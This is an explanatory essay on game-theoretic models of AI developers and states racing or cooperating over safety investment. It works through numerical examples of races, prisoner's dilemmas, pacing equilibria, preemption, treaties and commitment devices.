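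Negotiating the fee later solves only part of the problem, because the provider's fees are still less than the whole gain to its customers. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the provider and recover some of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. Charging by the token (the unit of text that a model processes) instead of by subscription makes firms use the model less, and the provider then invests less in safety.

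Standards can also be too strict in both models. Firms that cannot comply at a profit may stop using the AI model, and the provider may leave the market. Both models also assume perfect enforcement and give the companies a financial reason to make their product safer. Like Tsoy's model, Laufer and colleagues' model leaves out disasters whose costs fall mostly on people outside the supply chain.

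## Safety investment when there is a prize for being first

In the games described so far, a developer that invests in safety loses only what it invests. In a race it can lose more, because the money, computing power or time it gives to safety would have brought it closer to finishing first. Its contribution makes its rivals both safer and more likely to win.

Raising the common fund's multiplier can remove the loss from contributing and leave only the loss from the prize. If the fund multiplies contributions by 6, each of the five developers gets back 1.2 for each unit it gives and has no reason to free ride. If one of them will also win a prize worth 50, and each unit a developer gives lowers its own chance of winning by one percentage point, it loses another 0.5 per unit on average. Giving a unit then leaves it 0.3 worse off, so it keeps its money. The group as a whole loses nothing through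 the prize, because one of the five wins it in any case. With the original multiplier of 2, a contributor would lose 0.6 per unit without the prize and 1.1 with it. Sharing the prize equally, whoever wins, would remove the 0.5 loss but not the 0.6 loss.

### A race decided by capability and safety

Most later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends its model. Each developer has a random capability, here between 0 and 1, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk. It is the probability that the winner's AI causes no disaster, so a level of 0.4 means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

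A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e* to a developer, where *e* is the level of enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0, the developer is as happy with the rival's win as with its own, and at 1 it finds the rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the developers know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second developer can win by choosing a level just below 0.4. That is worth almost 0.4 to it, compared with 0.3 from losing, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4, the second developer would have to drop to 0.2 to win, which is worth no more than losing. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. Here that level is 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of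 disaster. With an enmity of 1 the chance would be 80 percent, and with an enmity of 0.2 or less the leader could be completely safe and still win.

This model comes close to isolating the effect of the prize, because it has no free riding and safety's only downside for a developer is lost speed. Developers that don't care who wins all choose full safety.

More developers make the race more dangerous because they shrink the leader's lead. With an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent for two developers and 83 percent for five. With an enmity of 0.5, the chances are 42 and 67 percent.

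Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk. When two developers know how their capabilities compare, a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. If they have an enmity of 1 and know neither their own capability nor their rival's, a cut of 0.01 in safety raises a developer's chance of winning by only about one percentage point. Both then choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent instead of 67.

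Disclosure can make an uneven race safer and an even race more dangerous, which the average does not show. A leader that learns it is 0.8 ahead can raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.8, while two developers that learn they are level cut theirs to almost nothing. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied this problem in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), using a less rigid rule for who wins. In their model, states divide their resources between performance and safety, and better performance raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it.

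Bova and colleagues use the Armstrong model to test a windfall clause, a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose two developers with an enmity of 1 each promise to give away half, and each values a donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar it keeps. A safe win is then worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.3 to the loser, instead of 1 and 0. The average chance of disaster falls from 67 to 49 percent, and each developer's expected payoff rises from about 0.17 to 0.28. The developers gain because their competition is less likely to end in a disaster that destroys the prize. Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only when every competitor has joined, so that no developer waits for others to sign first. They concede that a company with a windfall that large might be powerful enough to break its promise.

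### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each developer has a budget instead of a fixed capability. It divides this budget between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

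When more developers share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction of them into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of developers, each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI but races anyway, while below that number each can expect to gain. Giving every developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe below the critical number and raises it above.

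A small example with the same structure shows why. The chance that the winner causes a disaster equals the share of its budget it spent on speed. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the others 0, and a disaster gives every developer −1. All developers discount future payoffs at 10 percent a year. A developer working alone with a small budget, all of it spent on speed, would take ten years on average to finish. A large budget is ten times as big.

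| Developers | Chance of disaster, small budgets | Chance of disaster, large budgets | Expected payoff of each, large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 28% | −0.13 |

The effect of larger budgets on safety reverses at three developers here. A developer that speeds up becomes more likely to end the race now with its own system, instead of waiting to see how the race turns out. With one or two developers, waiting has some value, and larger budgets increase that value because AGI arrives sooner, so each developer has reason to be more careful. With five, waiting has negative value because a rival may well cause a disaster, and larger budgets bring that disaster closer, which makes finishing first more attractive. Splitting a fixed pool has a bigger effect in this example. If two developers share the single developer's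 large budget, the chance of disaster rises from 14 to 22 percent, and if five share it, to 27 percent.

The last row also shows why developers stay in a race even when their expected payoff is negative. If one of the five quit, the other four would carry on, and the one that quit would still suffer from any disasters they caused but have no chance of the prize. Its expected payoff would fall from −0.13 to −0.25. In UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the paper, Dziuda gives the same reason for racing at a loss. This would explain how the head of a company can sincerely warn about AI, build it as fast as possible and ask for regulation.

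Limits on computing power can backfire in a market with few developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest having fewer competitors and giving each more support. They also see some merit in a public AI project that puts safety first, since it could make private rivals more cautious.

However, the advice to keep the number of developers low depends on how the danger arises. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analyses an activity that threatens everybody once it passes an unknown threshold. There too, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless.

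### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

Gan quantifies the prize and the shared hazard. In his main scenario, three developers each put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety. The dangerous period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. With this allocation, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurement.

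Going more slowly gives safety researchers longer to learn, which makes every later stage less dangerous, but it also means people spend more months living with dangerous systems. With Gan's numbers, the first effect is larger, so going more slowly reduces the overall risk.

He then asks how much risk an extra month of delay must remove before a developer accepts it. He calls this the hurdle and measures it in cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up. For *N* developers it is

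hurdle = *r* + (*N* − 1) × *r* + (*N* − 1) × *κ* × *π*

The first term, *r*, is the discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, which reflects people's preference for getting a given gain sooner. The second is the hazard externality, which arises because a developer counts only its own share of the danger it adds by moving faster. The third is the contest for the prize. It depends on *κ*, how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds against a rival (about 7.5 percent), and on *π*, the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake (one half).

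With three developers, discounting contributes 0.25 percent a month, the hazard externality 0.50 and the contest 7.5, for a total of about 8.3. A developer that delays by a month loses 0.25 percent through discounting and 2.5 percent through worse odds of winning. Since the developer counts only a third of the hazard, the reduction in hazard has to be three times that loss to justify the delay. Under a common rule that bound all three, a reduction of 0.25 percent would be enough, because no developer would fall behind another.

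Gan chose *κ* to make the model reproduce the assumed 50 percent research share, so the size of the contest term depends on that assumption. The result is that if developers race this fast in a world this dangerous, discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain their speed, because the two add up to only 0.75 percent.

Removing one force at a time gives a better sense of their importance.

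| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, which is 91 percent of the 69-point reduction that a common rule would achieve. If the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger will give up an advantage, including a better chance at the prize, only for a reduction in danger three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the reduction.

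The ranking changes when Gan starts from a lower chance of catastrophe. At 25 percent, the contest's average share drops to 44 percent, so the shared hazard matters more. Below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* fits, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push developers beyond the assumed research share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not ask about his scenario, but anyone who puts its risk that low can't use his model to conclude that the prize is the main problem.

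Spending more on safety helps less than expected if developers can still choose their speed. When every developer has five times as much computing power for safety, racing developers raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule, the risk with the same safety spending is 4 percent.

Restraint by one developer also does little to reduce the risk. If one of the three slows to the common-rule pace, its rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls only to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will slow down when a developer credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model with three developers, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would have without it, and by speeding up if it is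 worth less.

Developers in this model also slow to the common-rule pace if they publish every capability finding immediately. Each discovery then advances all three equally, so nobody can get ahead and the contest disappears. Sharing also removes the hazard externality. When research is separate, a developer that speeds up alone gets the full time saving but adds only a third of the danger that would come from all three speeding up. When research is shared, its extra effort advances the common frontier only a third as far as the same effort by all three would. It gets a third of the time saving and a third of the added danger, so it faces the same tradeoff as the group.

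Real publication would fall short of the full publication in Gan's model. A delay before release would give the publisher a head start, developers would keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read the rest. Gan acknowledges all three problems. His model also leaves out the cost of research beyond its effect on timing and risk, so developers have no reason to leave expensive work to each other. The model therefore probably understates how much full publication would slow them. Full publication would also give dangerous capabilities to people the model doesn't include.

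### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Much of the public argument reduces these choices to racing or holding back. The usual case for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe and reject this reasoning in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

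Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a condition for when the usual case is right. Two countries can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate. The first to succeed gets *A* and the second gets *B*. Two countries at the same pace have equal chances, while a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

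(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is a country's expected gain from accelerating alone. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, it is 2. If the shared cost is less than 2, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If the cost is more than 2, holding back together is also an equilibrium, but each country has to trust the other to hold back. Racing together remains an equilibrium however high the cost, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will bear *c* either way.

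The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the chance of disaster explicit. Let *q* be the chance that whoever wins loses control of its AI, *W* the value of winning, −*W* the value of losing to a rival, and −*D* the value of a disaster. If both hold back, nothing changes and each gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so wins and losses cancel and only the expected disaster is left. The payoffs, with the letters used for the small games above, are then

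*T* = (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, *R* = 0, *P* = −*qD*, *S* = −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*

The table sets *W* at 10 and changes what the developers believe about disaster.

| Chance of disaster | Cost of disaster | Race alone (*T*) | Both hold back (*R*) | Both race (*P*) | Hold back alone (*S*) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 90 | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |
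| 20% | 10 | 6 | 0 | −2 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 10 | −2 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Stag hunt |

The game changes type when racing alone is worth 0, which happens when *q* equals *W*/(*W* + *D*). This crossover is a 10 percent chance of disaster if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if it is only as bad as winning is good. The essay therefore argues that an agreement does not require believing that disaster is likely, and that several heads of AI companies already hold beliefs consistent with an agreement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, for example, have each given a probability of 10 percent or more.

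Even past the crossover, developers may not cooperate, because each should hold back only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. In the second row, that likelihood must be at least 44 percent. With a 12 percent chance of disaster and a cost of 90, just past the crossover, the threshold is about 81 percent. As in the threshold game, cooperation takes more trust when the danger is moderate than when it is severe. The essay treats verification as the hard part of an agreement.

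Differences in belief make matters worse, because one less worried developer is enough to start a race. Suppose one developer puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent and the other at 20, and both put the loss from a disaster at 90. The less worried developer races whatever the other does. The more worried one knows this and races too, since its expected payoff is −18 if it races and −26 if it holds back. Similarly, in Polborn's model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium.

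*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that the size of the catastrophe deters no one, because the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. This is true only for a developer that expects its rival to race, as in the second row of the table, where the expected disaster lowers the developer's payoff by 18 whether or not it joins the race. If the rival holds back, there is no disaster unless the developer itself races, and the fear of causing one makes holding back worthwhile.

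The cancellation also requires that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that each developer's AI has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, even if it finishes second. Two racers then have a 36 percent chance of causing at least one disaster, and racing together is worth −32.4 to each. Holding back while the other races is still worth −26. Each developer now does better by holding back regardless of what its rival does, so there is no dilemma. People who agree about how bad a disaster would be can therefore still disagree about whether developers face a dilemma, depending on whether they think a second dangerous project adds to the danger once the first exists.

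The value of winning is just as uncertain. If *W* were 4 instead of 10, the first row of the table would become a stag hunt as well. A RAND report on early leads in AGI contrasts two views. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until the lead disappears, as they have with earlier technologies. In the second, AGI differs enough from those technologies for a leader to stay ahead permanently. Someone who holds the first view should set *W* much lower than someone who holds the second.

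### A pause in each state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that two rival states could each choose to pause work on artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant thinking, without giving up any self-interest. In their model, a state that races has a safety level *s* of 0.85, meaning a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. Its expected payoff is

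chance of winning × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + chance of losing × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*]

where *s*′ is the rival's safety level and *C* is the cost of losing control of the AI. A safe win is worth 1, so *C* is a multiple of the value of winning. *W* here runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of that value the loser misses out on.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a small lead matters a great deal (Roussel and colleagues' case of low technological uncertainty). A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. It gains from doing so if *C* is below 1.6, so both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to do what the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses even if its rival races.

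That last range exists because a state that pauses can still win, about 18 percent of the time against a racing rival, and its victory is safe. The essay's model has no such range, because there racing is always the best reply to a racing rival. So "pause" here is closer to careful development than to a full stop. If it meant that nobody built the system unless somebody raced, and a lone racer was sure to win, racing while the rival paused would be the better choice until *C* reached about 5.7, the essay's crossover for a 15 percent risk. The case for a true moratorium is therefore weaker than the threshold of 1.6 suggests, though it does not disappear.

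Smaller stakes and more uncertainty both make a pause easier. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the winner takes everything but technological uncertainty doubles, they instead fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting safety no longer improves the odds of winning as much.

When states are unequally capable, the leader can pause while the laggard keeps racing. A state that would win 90 percent of the time at equal safety pauses on its own once *C* exceeds about 1. Its rival races until *C* reaches about 3.7, because cutting corners on safety is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a joint pause easier, in line with Armstrong's result on information, but they have not modelled this.

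They also argue that governments increasingly see *C* as high. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that several countries set up afterwards. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence and organised some of those letters. The evidence suggests growing concern, but signing a declaration doesn't show whether a government thinks losing control would be as bad as winning is good, or ten times worse. In this model, that difference determines whether a government races or pauses.

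## How shared restraint holds or breaks down over time

The games described so far give each developer a single decision. In practice, a developer that pauses can start again next month, and its rivals can respond. A developer that would keep its money in a single round may therefore go on contributing if the others would stop contributing once it stopped. But cheating can stay hidden for a while, and a developer that expects cooperation to end may want to stop first.

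### Repeating the five-developer game

Suppose the five developers play the common-fund game every year. As before, each ends a round with 20 units if all contribute, 10 if none does, and 26 if it alone holds back. They follow a rule called a grim trigger, under which each contributes every year until somebody holds back and then never contributes again.

Whether the rule works depends on the discount factor *δ*, which is what a unit received next year is worth today. A developer that always contributes gets 20 a year, which is worth 20/(1 − *δ*) in total. One that cheats gets 26 this year and 10 in every later year, worth 26 + 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Contributing is at least as good when

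20 ≥ 26 × (1 − *δ*) + 10 × *δ*

which means that *δ* must be at least 0.375. The threat is credible because once the others have stopped contributing, stopping is each developer's best reply.

This assumes that the others notice the cheating within a year. In the common-fund game they would, because their payout from the fund would drop from 20 to 16, but a cut in safety testing may not show for years. If the others take three years to notice, the cheater collects 26 three times, and the condition becomes *δ*³ ≥ 0.375, so the discount factor must be at least 0.72.

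The discount factor also reflects the chance that the game ends. A developer that values next year's money at 95 percent of this year's, and sees a 30 percent chance each year that the competition will end, has a *δ* of about 0.67. That is enough to sustain cooperation if the others notice cheating within a year, but not if they take three. If everyone knows which year is the last, cooperation collapses. Nobody contributes in the last year because there is no later cooperation to lose, so threatening to stop contributing that year can't deter cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

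A temporary punishment can deter cheating almost as well as a permanent one. If everyone stops contributing for two years and then starts again, a cheater gains 6 units now and loses 10 in each of the next two years. This deters cheating when *δ* is at least 0.42. Temporary punishment is useful because inspectors make mistakes. If they raise a false alarm in one year out of 20, a permanent punishment (a "grim trigger") will end cooperation after 20 years on average, even if nobody cheats.

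Having many developers threatens cooperation less than Hume's example of the thousand neighbours suggests. With a thousand developers and the same doubled fund, the *δ* required to sustain cooperation is still just under 0.5. The main difficulty is noticing when one developer cheats and persuading the other 999 to end a working arrangement over it.

The threat also has no effect on a developer that gains nothing from cooperating. The developer with the smallest stake in the earlier rising-cost game, for example, would prefer the punishment to continued cooperation.

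### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) at every moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than full speed. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm exceeds it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm.

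A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. Suppose, for illustration, that *α* is 40 percent a year at full speed, *β* is 20 percent, the threshold rises at half of full speed, and both firms discount future profits at *r* = 25 percent a year. This discount rate is high, but in the model, *r* must exceed the 20 percent a year at which profits would grow if both firms raced.

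The firms start level with each other, exactly on the threshold. They can race, which means going at full speed forever, or pace, which means advancing only as fast as the threshold. Under pacing, a firm that is ahead may also wait for the other to catch up. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ* a year. As multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, the two courses are worth

joint pacing = 1 / [*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)]

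joint racing = 1 / [*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)]

Pacing gives slower growth and no danger. Racing gives faster growth, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Joint pacing pays more when

*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The discount rate doesn't affect whether the firms do better by pacing or racing. In the example, racing adds 10 percentage points a year to profit growth, so both firms do better by pacing if the hazard is above 10 percent a year.

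Pacing is an equilibrium only if neither firm can gain by speeding up alone. If each firm can immediately see and match the other's speed, a firm that speeds up never gets ahead and only starts a joint race. Pacing can therefore last whenever both firms do better by pacing than by racing, so the cutoff is still 10 percent.

Racing has a different cutoff. When both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but benefits from its rival's slower progress. A firm that slows down alone doesn't get that benefit, so it loses (1 − *g*)*α*, or 20 percentage points of growth a year. It also makes the world safer only if it is ahead, since otherwise its rival determines the hazard. A leading firm will therefore slow down against a rival that always races only if the hazard is above 20 percent. When the hazard is between 10 and 20 percent, both firms would be better off pacing, but racing is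 also an equilibrium.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibria | Longest delay in detection at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing | Pacing fails even without a delay |
| 11% | 6.7 | 6.3 | Racing and pacing | 8 months |
| 15% | 6.7 | 5 | Racing and pacing | 4 years |
| 25% | 6.7 | 3.3 | Pacing | Any |

Firms in the middle range can keep racing to avoid a tiny loss. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, loses about 1.5 percent of its expected profits compared with racing from the start.

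Whether restraint holds also depends on how far ahead of safety the firms already are. Even during a pause, systems above the threshold remain dangerous until safety catches up. With a hazard of 15 percent, two evenly matched firms in the example will wait only if safety catches up within about 15 months. If it would take longer, they prefer to keep racing and accept the risk. An agreement that would have held early may therefore fail later, even at the same hazard.

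Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. If the threshold rises at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50, the two cutoffs fall from 10 and 20 percent to 4 and 8 percent. But the model treats safety progress as free. If the firms had to fund it themselves, they would also face the free-riding problem of the common fund. The model also counts only the firms' lost profits, so firms that cared about harm to others would start pacing at a lower hazard.

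### Hidden capabilities

The last column of the table comes from a version of the model in which a firm's new capabilities stay secret until it deploys them. A firm that stops pacing therefore builds a lead before its rival can detect the change. The rival responds by racing, but it never closes the gap because both firms are now moving at full speed.

At a hazard of 11 percent, joint pacing is only slightly better than joint racing, so a small lead is enough to make cheating worthwhile, and pacing fails if capabilities stay hidden for more than about eight months. At 15 percent, firms have more to lose from a race, and pacing can survive if capabilities stay hidden for up to about four years. Above 20 percent, pacing can last however long they stay hidden, because a firm would not want to race even if its rival could not detect it. But racing together also remains a Nash equilibrium, because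 if one firm slows down alone, the hazard then depends on its rival.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as the research organisation METR work inside the company. Their model may understate the case for such commitments, because it assumes that a system creates no danger until its developer deploys it. If a system could cause harm during training or internal use, the secrecy that tempts firms would also be dangerous.

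### Releasing early, or waiting for someone else to try

A developer can also show restraint by testing a finished product before release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make firms release too early or, for different reasons, too late.

In their model, two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. A firm can release it now, which reveals whether it is safe, or spend the first period testing it and decide in the second. Suppose a safe product earns 1 per period in a market without rivals, while an unsafe one costs its maker 1 in liability, after which the firm withdraws it. If both firms release at the same time, they split the gains and losses. A firm that releases first keeps the larger share of the market when the other arrives. Suppose also that the two products are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. The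 model then gives these expected payoffs per firm:

| Chance that the products are unsafe | Chance that a test detects it | First mover's later market share | Both wait | Release alone | Wait while the rival releases | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 90% | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 100% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

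The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited. The middle row is a stag hunt, because a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome in the stag hunt, in which both release early, a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

In the bottom row, the problem is reversed. The tests are less reliable and being first is worth less, so each firm would like the other to release its product first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Both wait, although they would earn more by releasing together. This is a free-rider problem over information, in which contributing means taking the risk of going first.

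However, waiting is a mistake here only for the firms, whose liability may cover just a small part of the harm to the public. When the total harm is large, Choi and colleagues find that society does best if both firms wait, unless later benefits count for much more than early ones. In the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period of damage, so it does not describe a system that nobody can switch off.

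Firms are more likely to race to release when their products are similar. If one firm's product is safe, its rival's probably is too, so a firm that waits can expect to face an established competitor. Higher liability can correct what the firms would choose jointly, but it does not remove the advantage of being first. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for regulating risky releases directly, especially where the fear of missing out drives the race.

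### Deploying before a rival does

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, considers two states that can each deploy AGI irreversibly, with the whole prize going to the first to do so. Suppose the prize is worth *V*, deployment costs 10, and the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, each state loses 100, which is an expected loss of 20. The state that deploys first expects 0.8*V* − 30, and the other expects −20.

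Going first is better than going second once *V* exceeds 12.5, whatever the size of the disaster, because the shared loss cancels out. But deployment yields an expected gain only when *V* exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where a state deploys at an expected loss to avoid coming second. If the disaster causes a loss of 200 instead of 100, the region widens because its upper limit rises to 62.5.

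If both states hold off, each gets 0, so when *V* is 30 waiting is better than deploying, which has an expected value of −6. But if both expect a rush to deploy as soon as *V* reaches 37.5, the winner of that rush would get 0 and the loser −20, an average of −10, so deploying at 30 becomes the better choice. Once both expect deployment at 30, the same reasoning favours deploying at 25, and so on down to 12.5. The same logic applies in a repeated game with a known last round.

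Progress in safety can stop this. If the chance of a safe system rises to 95 percent by the time *V* reaches 37.5, the winner of the rush expects about 20.6 and the loser −5, an average of 7.8, so neither state has reason to deploy at 30. Tan's model lets safety improve over time, but it derives its thresholds from a comparison at a single moment, so it cannot show how fast that improvement must be.

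A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system would be safe with a probability of 80 percent and its rival's with 75, the smallest prize for which it would deploy falls from 12.5 to 6.25. In this case the size of the disaster does matter, and a larger one makes the state more willing to deploy. With the harm set at 200, the state would deploy for any prize, because the main benefit is stopping a rival it considers less careful.

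Tan proposes changing the payoffs. Deployment is worthwhile for the two states together only when *V* exceeds 62.5. Both would wait for that value if the first to deploy had to post a deposit of 200, twice the loss to each state, and forfeit it if its system proved unsafe. Giving 40 percent of the prize to the state that comes second would have the same effect. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit twice as large as the loss from global ruin, though a smaller one would still help.

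Tan is less optimistic about transparency than Fudenberg and Koh. In Tan's model, inspections calm both sides while AGI is far off. Near the end, they can reveal to a lagging state that its rival is about to deploy, and push it to release an unsafe system first. The models differ on this because only Tan's race has a finish line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind keeps earning profits and can still catch up, so learning of a rival's lead gives it no reason to risk everything.

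### How many states stay in an agreement

States could instead sign a treaty, but no higher authority can force them to join or stay. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), and a linear version of his model is simple enough to work through by hand.

Ten states can each contribute or not. Every contribution gives each of the ten states 1 and takes 2.5 from the contributor. A state acting alone will not contribute, because it would lose 2.5 to gain 1. States that sign an agreement choose what is best for them as a group. With *k* members, each member's contribution is worth *k* to the group, so they contribute if *k* is at least 3.

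An agreement of three gives each member 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, the remaining two stop contributing, and the state that left gets 0, so all three stay. A fourth member would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, but by staying outside it gets 3 without contributing. Larger agreements shrink for the same reason. If one of ten members leaves, the other nine still gain by contributing, so the one that left gets 9 instead of 7.5.

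Three states therefore join and seven free ride. The ten states get 22.5 in total, compared with 75 if all contributed. A higher cost would bring in more members but reduce the gains from cooperation. At a cost of 6.5, seven states join, while full cooperation would be worth only 3.5 to each state instead of 7.5.

The result looks much worse than in the repeated game, where all five developers could cooperate because they were willing to end their own cooperation to punish a cheat. Barrett instead assumes that the remaining members keep cooperating as long as they benefit, which is probably closer to how states behave after a single member leaves a large treaty. This assumption limits cooperation less if very few states can build frontier AI. With only three such states and the same costs and benefits, the stable agreement would include all of them.

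The ten states could also agree that the treaty takes effect only if all of them ratify it. Each would then have to choose between 7.5 and 0. But if one refused, the other nine would be tempted to sign a new treaty without it, and a state that foresaw this would refuse.

### Promises to match what others give

A condition like this would work if nobody could go back on it. Gudmundsson and Hougaard study players who commit through smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that their owners cannot change once running. Each player deposits money and submits a rule that sets its contribution based on what the others contribute. Another program then finds a set of contributions that fits all the rules, pays them out and returns the rest of the deposits.

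The recommended rule for the common fund is to match the average of the others' contributions, rounded down to a whole unit. If all five developers submit this rule, everyone can contribute 10 and end with 20. If one developer instead commits to giving nothing, the average that the others have to match falls, so they must give less, which lowers the average again. The only contributions that satisfy every rule are zero for everyone, and the free rider ends with 10. Even a small cut leaves a developer worse off, since one that commits to 9 brings everyone down to 9 and ends with 19.

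The rounding matters. If the others round up, a developer can commit to 7 while they still give 10, because the average of 9.25 becomes 10. That developer then ends with 21.8, more than it would get by cooperating fully.

These rules have the same effect in a single round that a grim trigger has in a repeated game. The players don't need to expect future rounds, and they can't exploit a delay in detection, because the program settles all contributions at once. Matching is also safe, because a developer that never gives more than the others' average always ends with at least its original 10 units.

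If each of the ten states could bind itself to contribute only when the other nine do, that would also solve Barrett's problem, because the nine could not carry on without the tenth. But the commitment must be one that a state cannot revoke, and a program can enforce that only for what it holds. It can hold money for a shared research fund, but not a promise to delay a training run. Someone would have to check whether the developer had kept that promise, and the problem of detection would return.

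### What equilibrium models can and cannot show

These models are most useful for testing arguments about whether developers will cooperate. Developers may fail to cooperate even when they would benefit from it, since Fudenberg and Koh's firms can race when both would prefer to pace. Cooperation is also possible when developers are tempted to cheat, since the prospect of a future response can outweigh the temptation.

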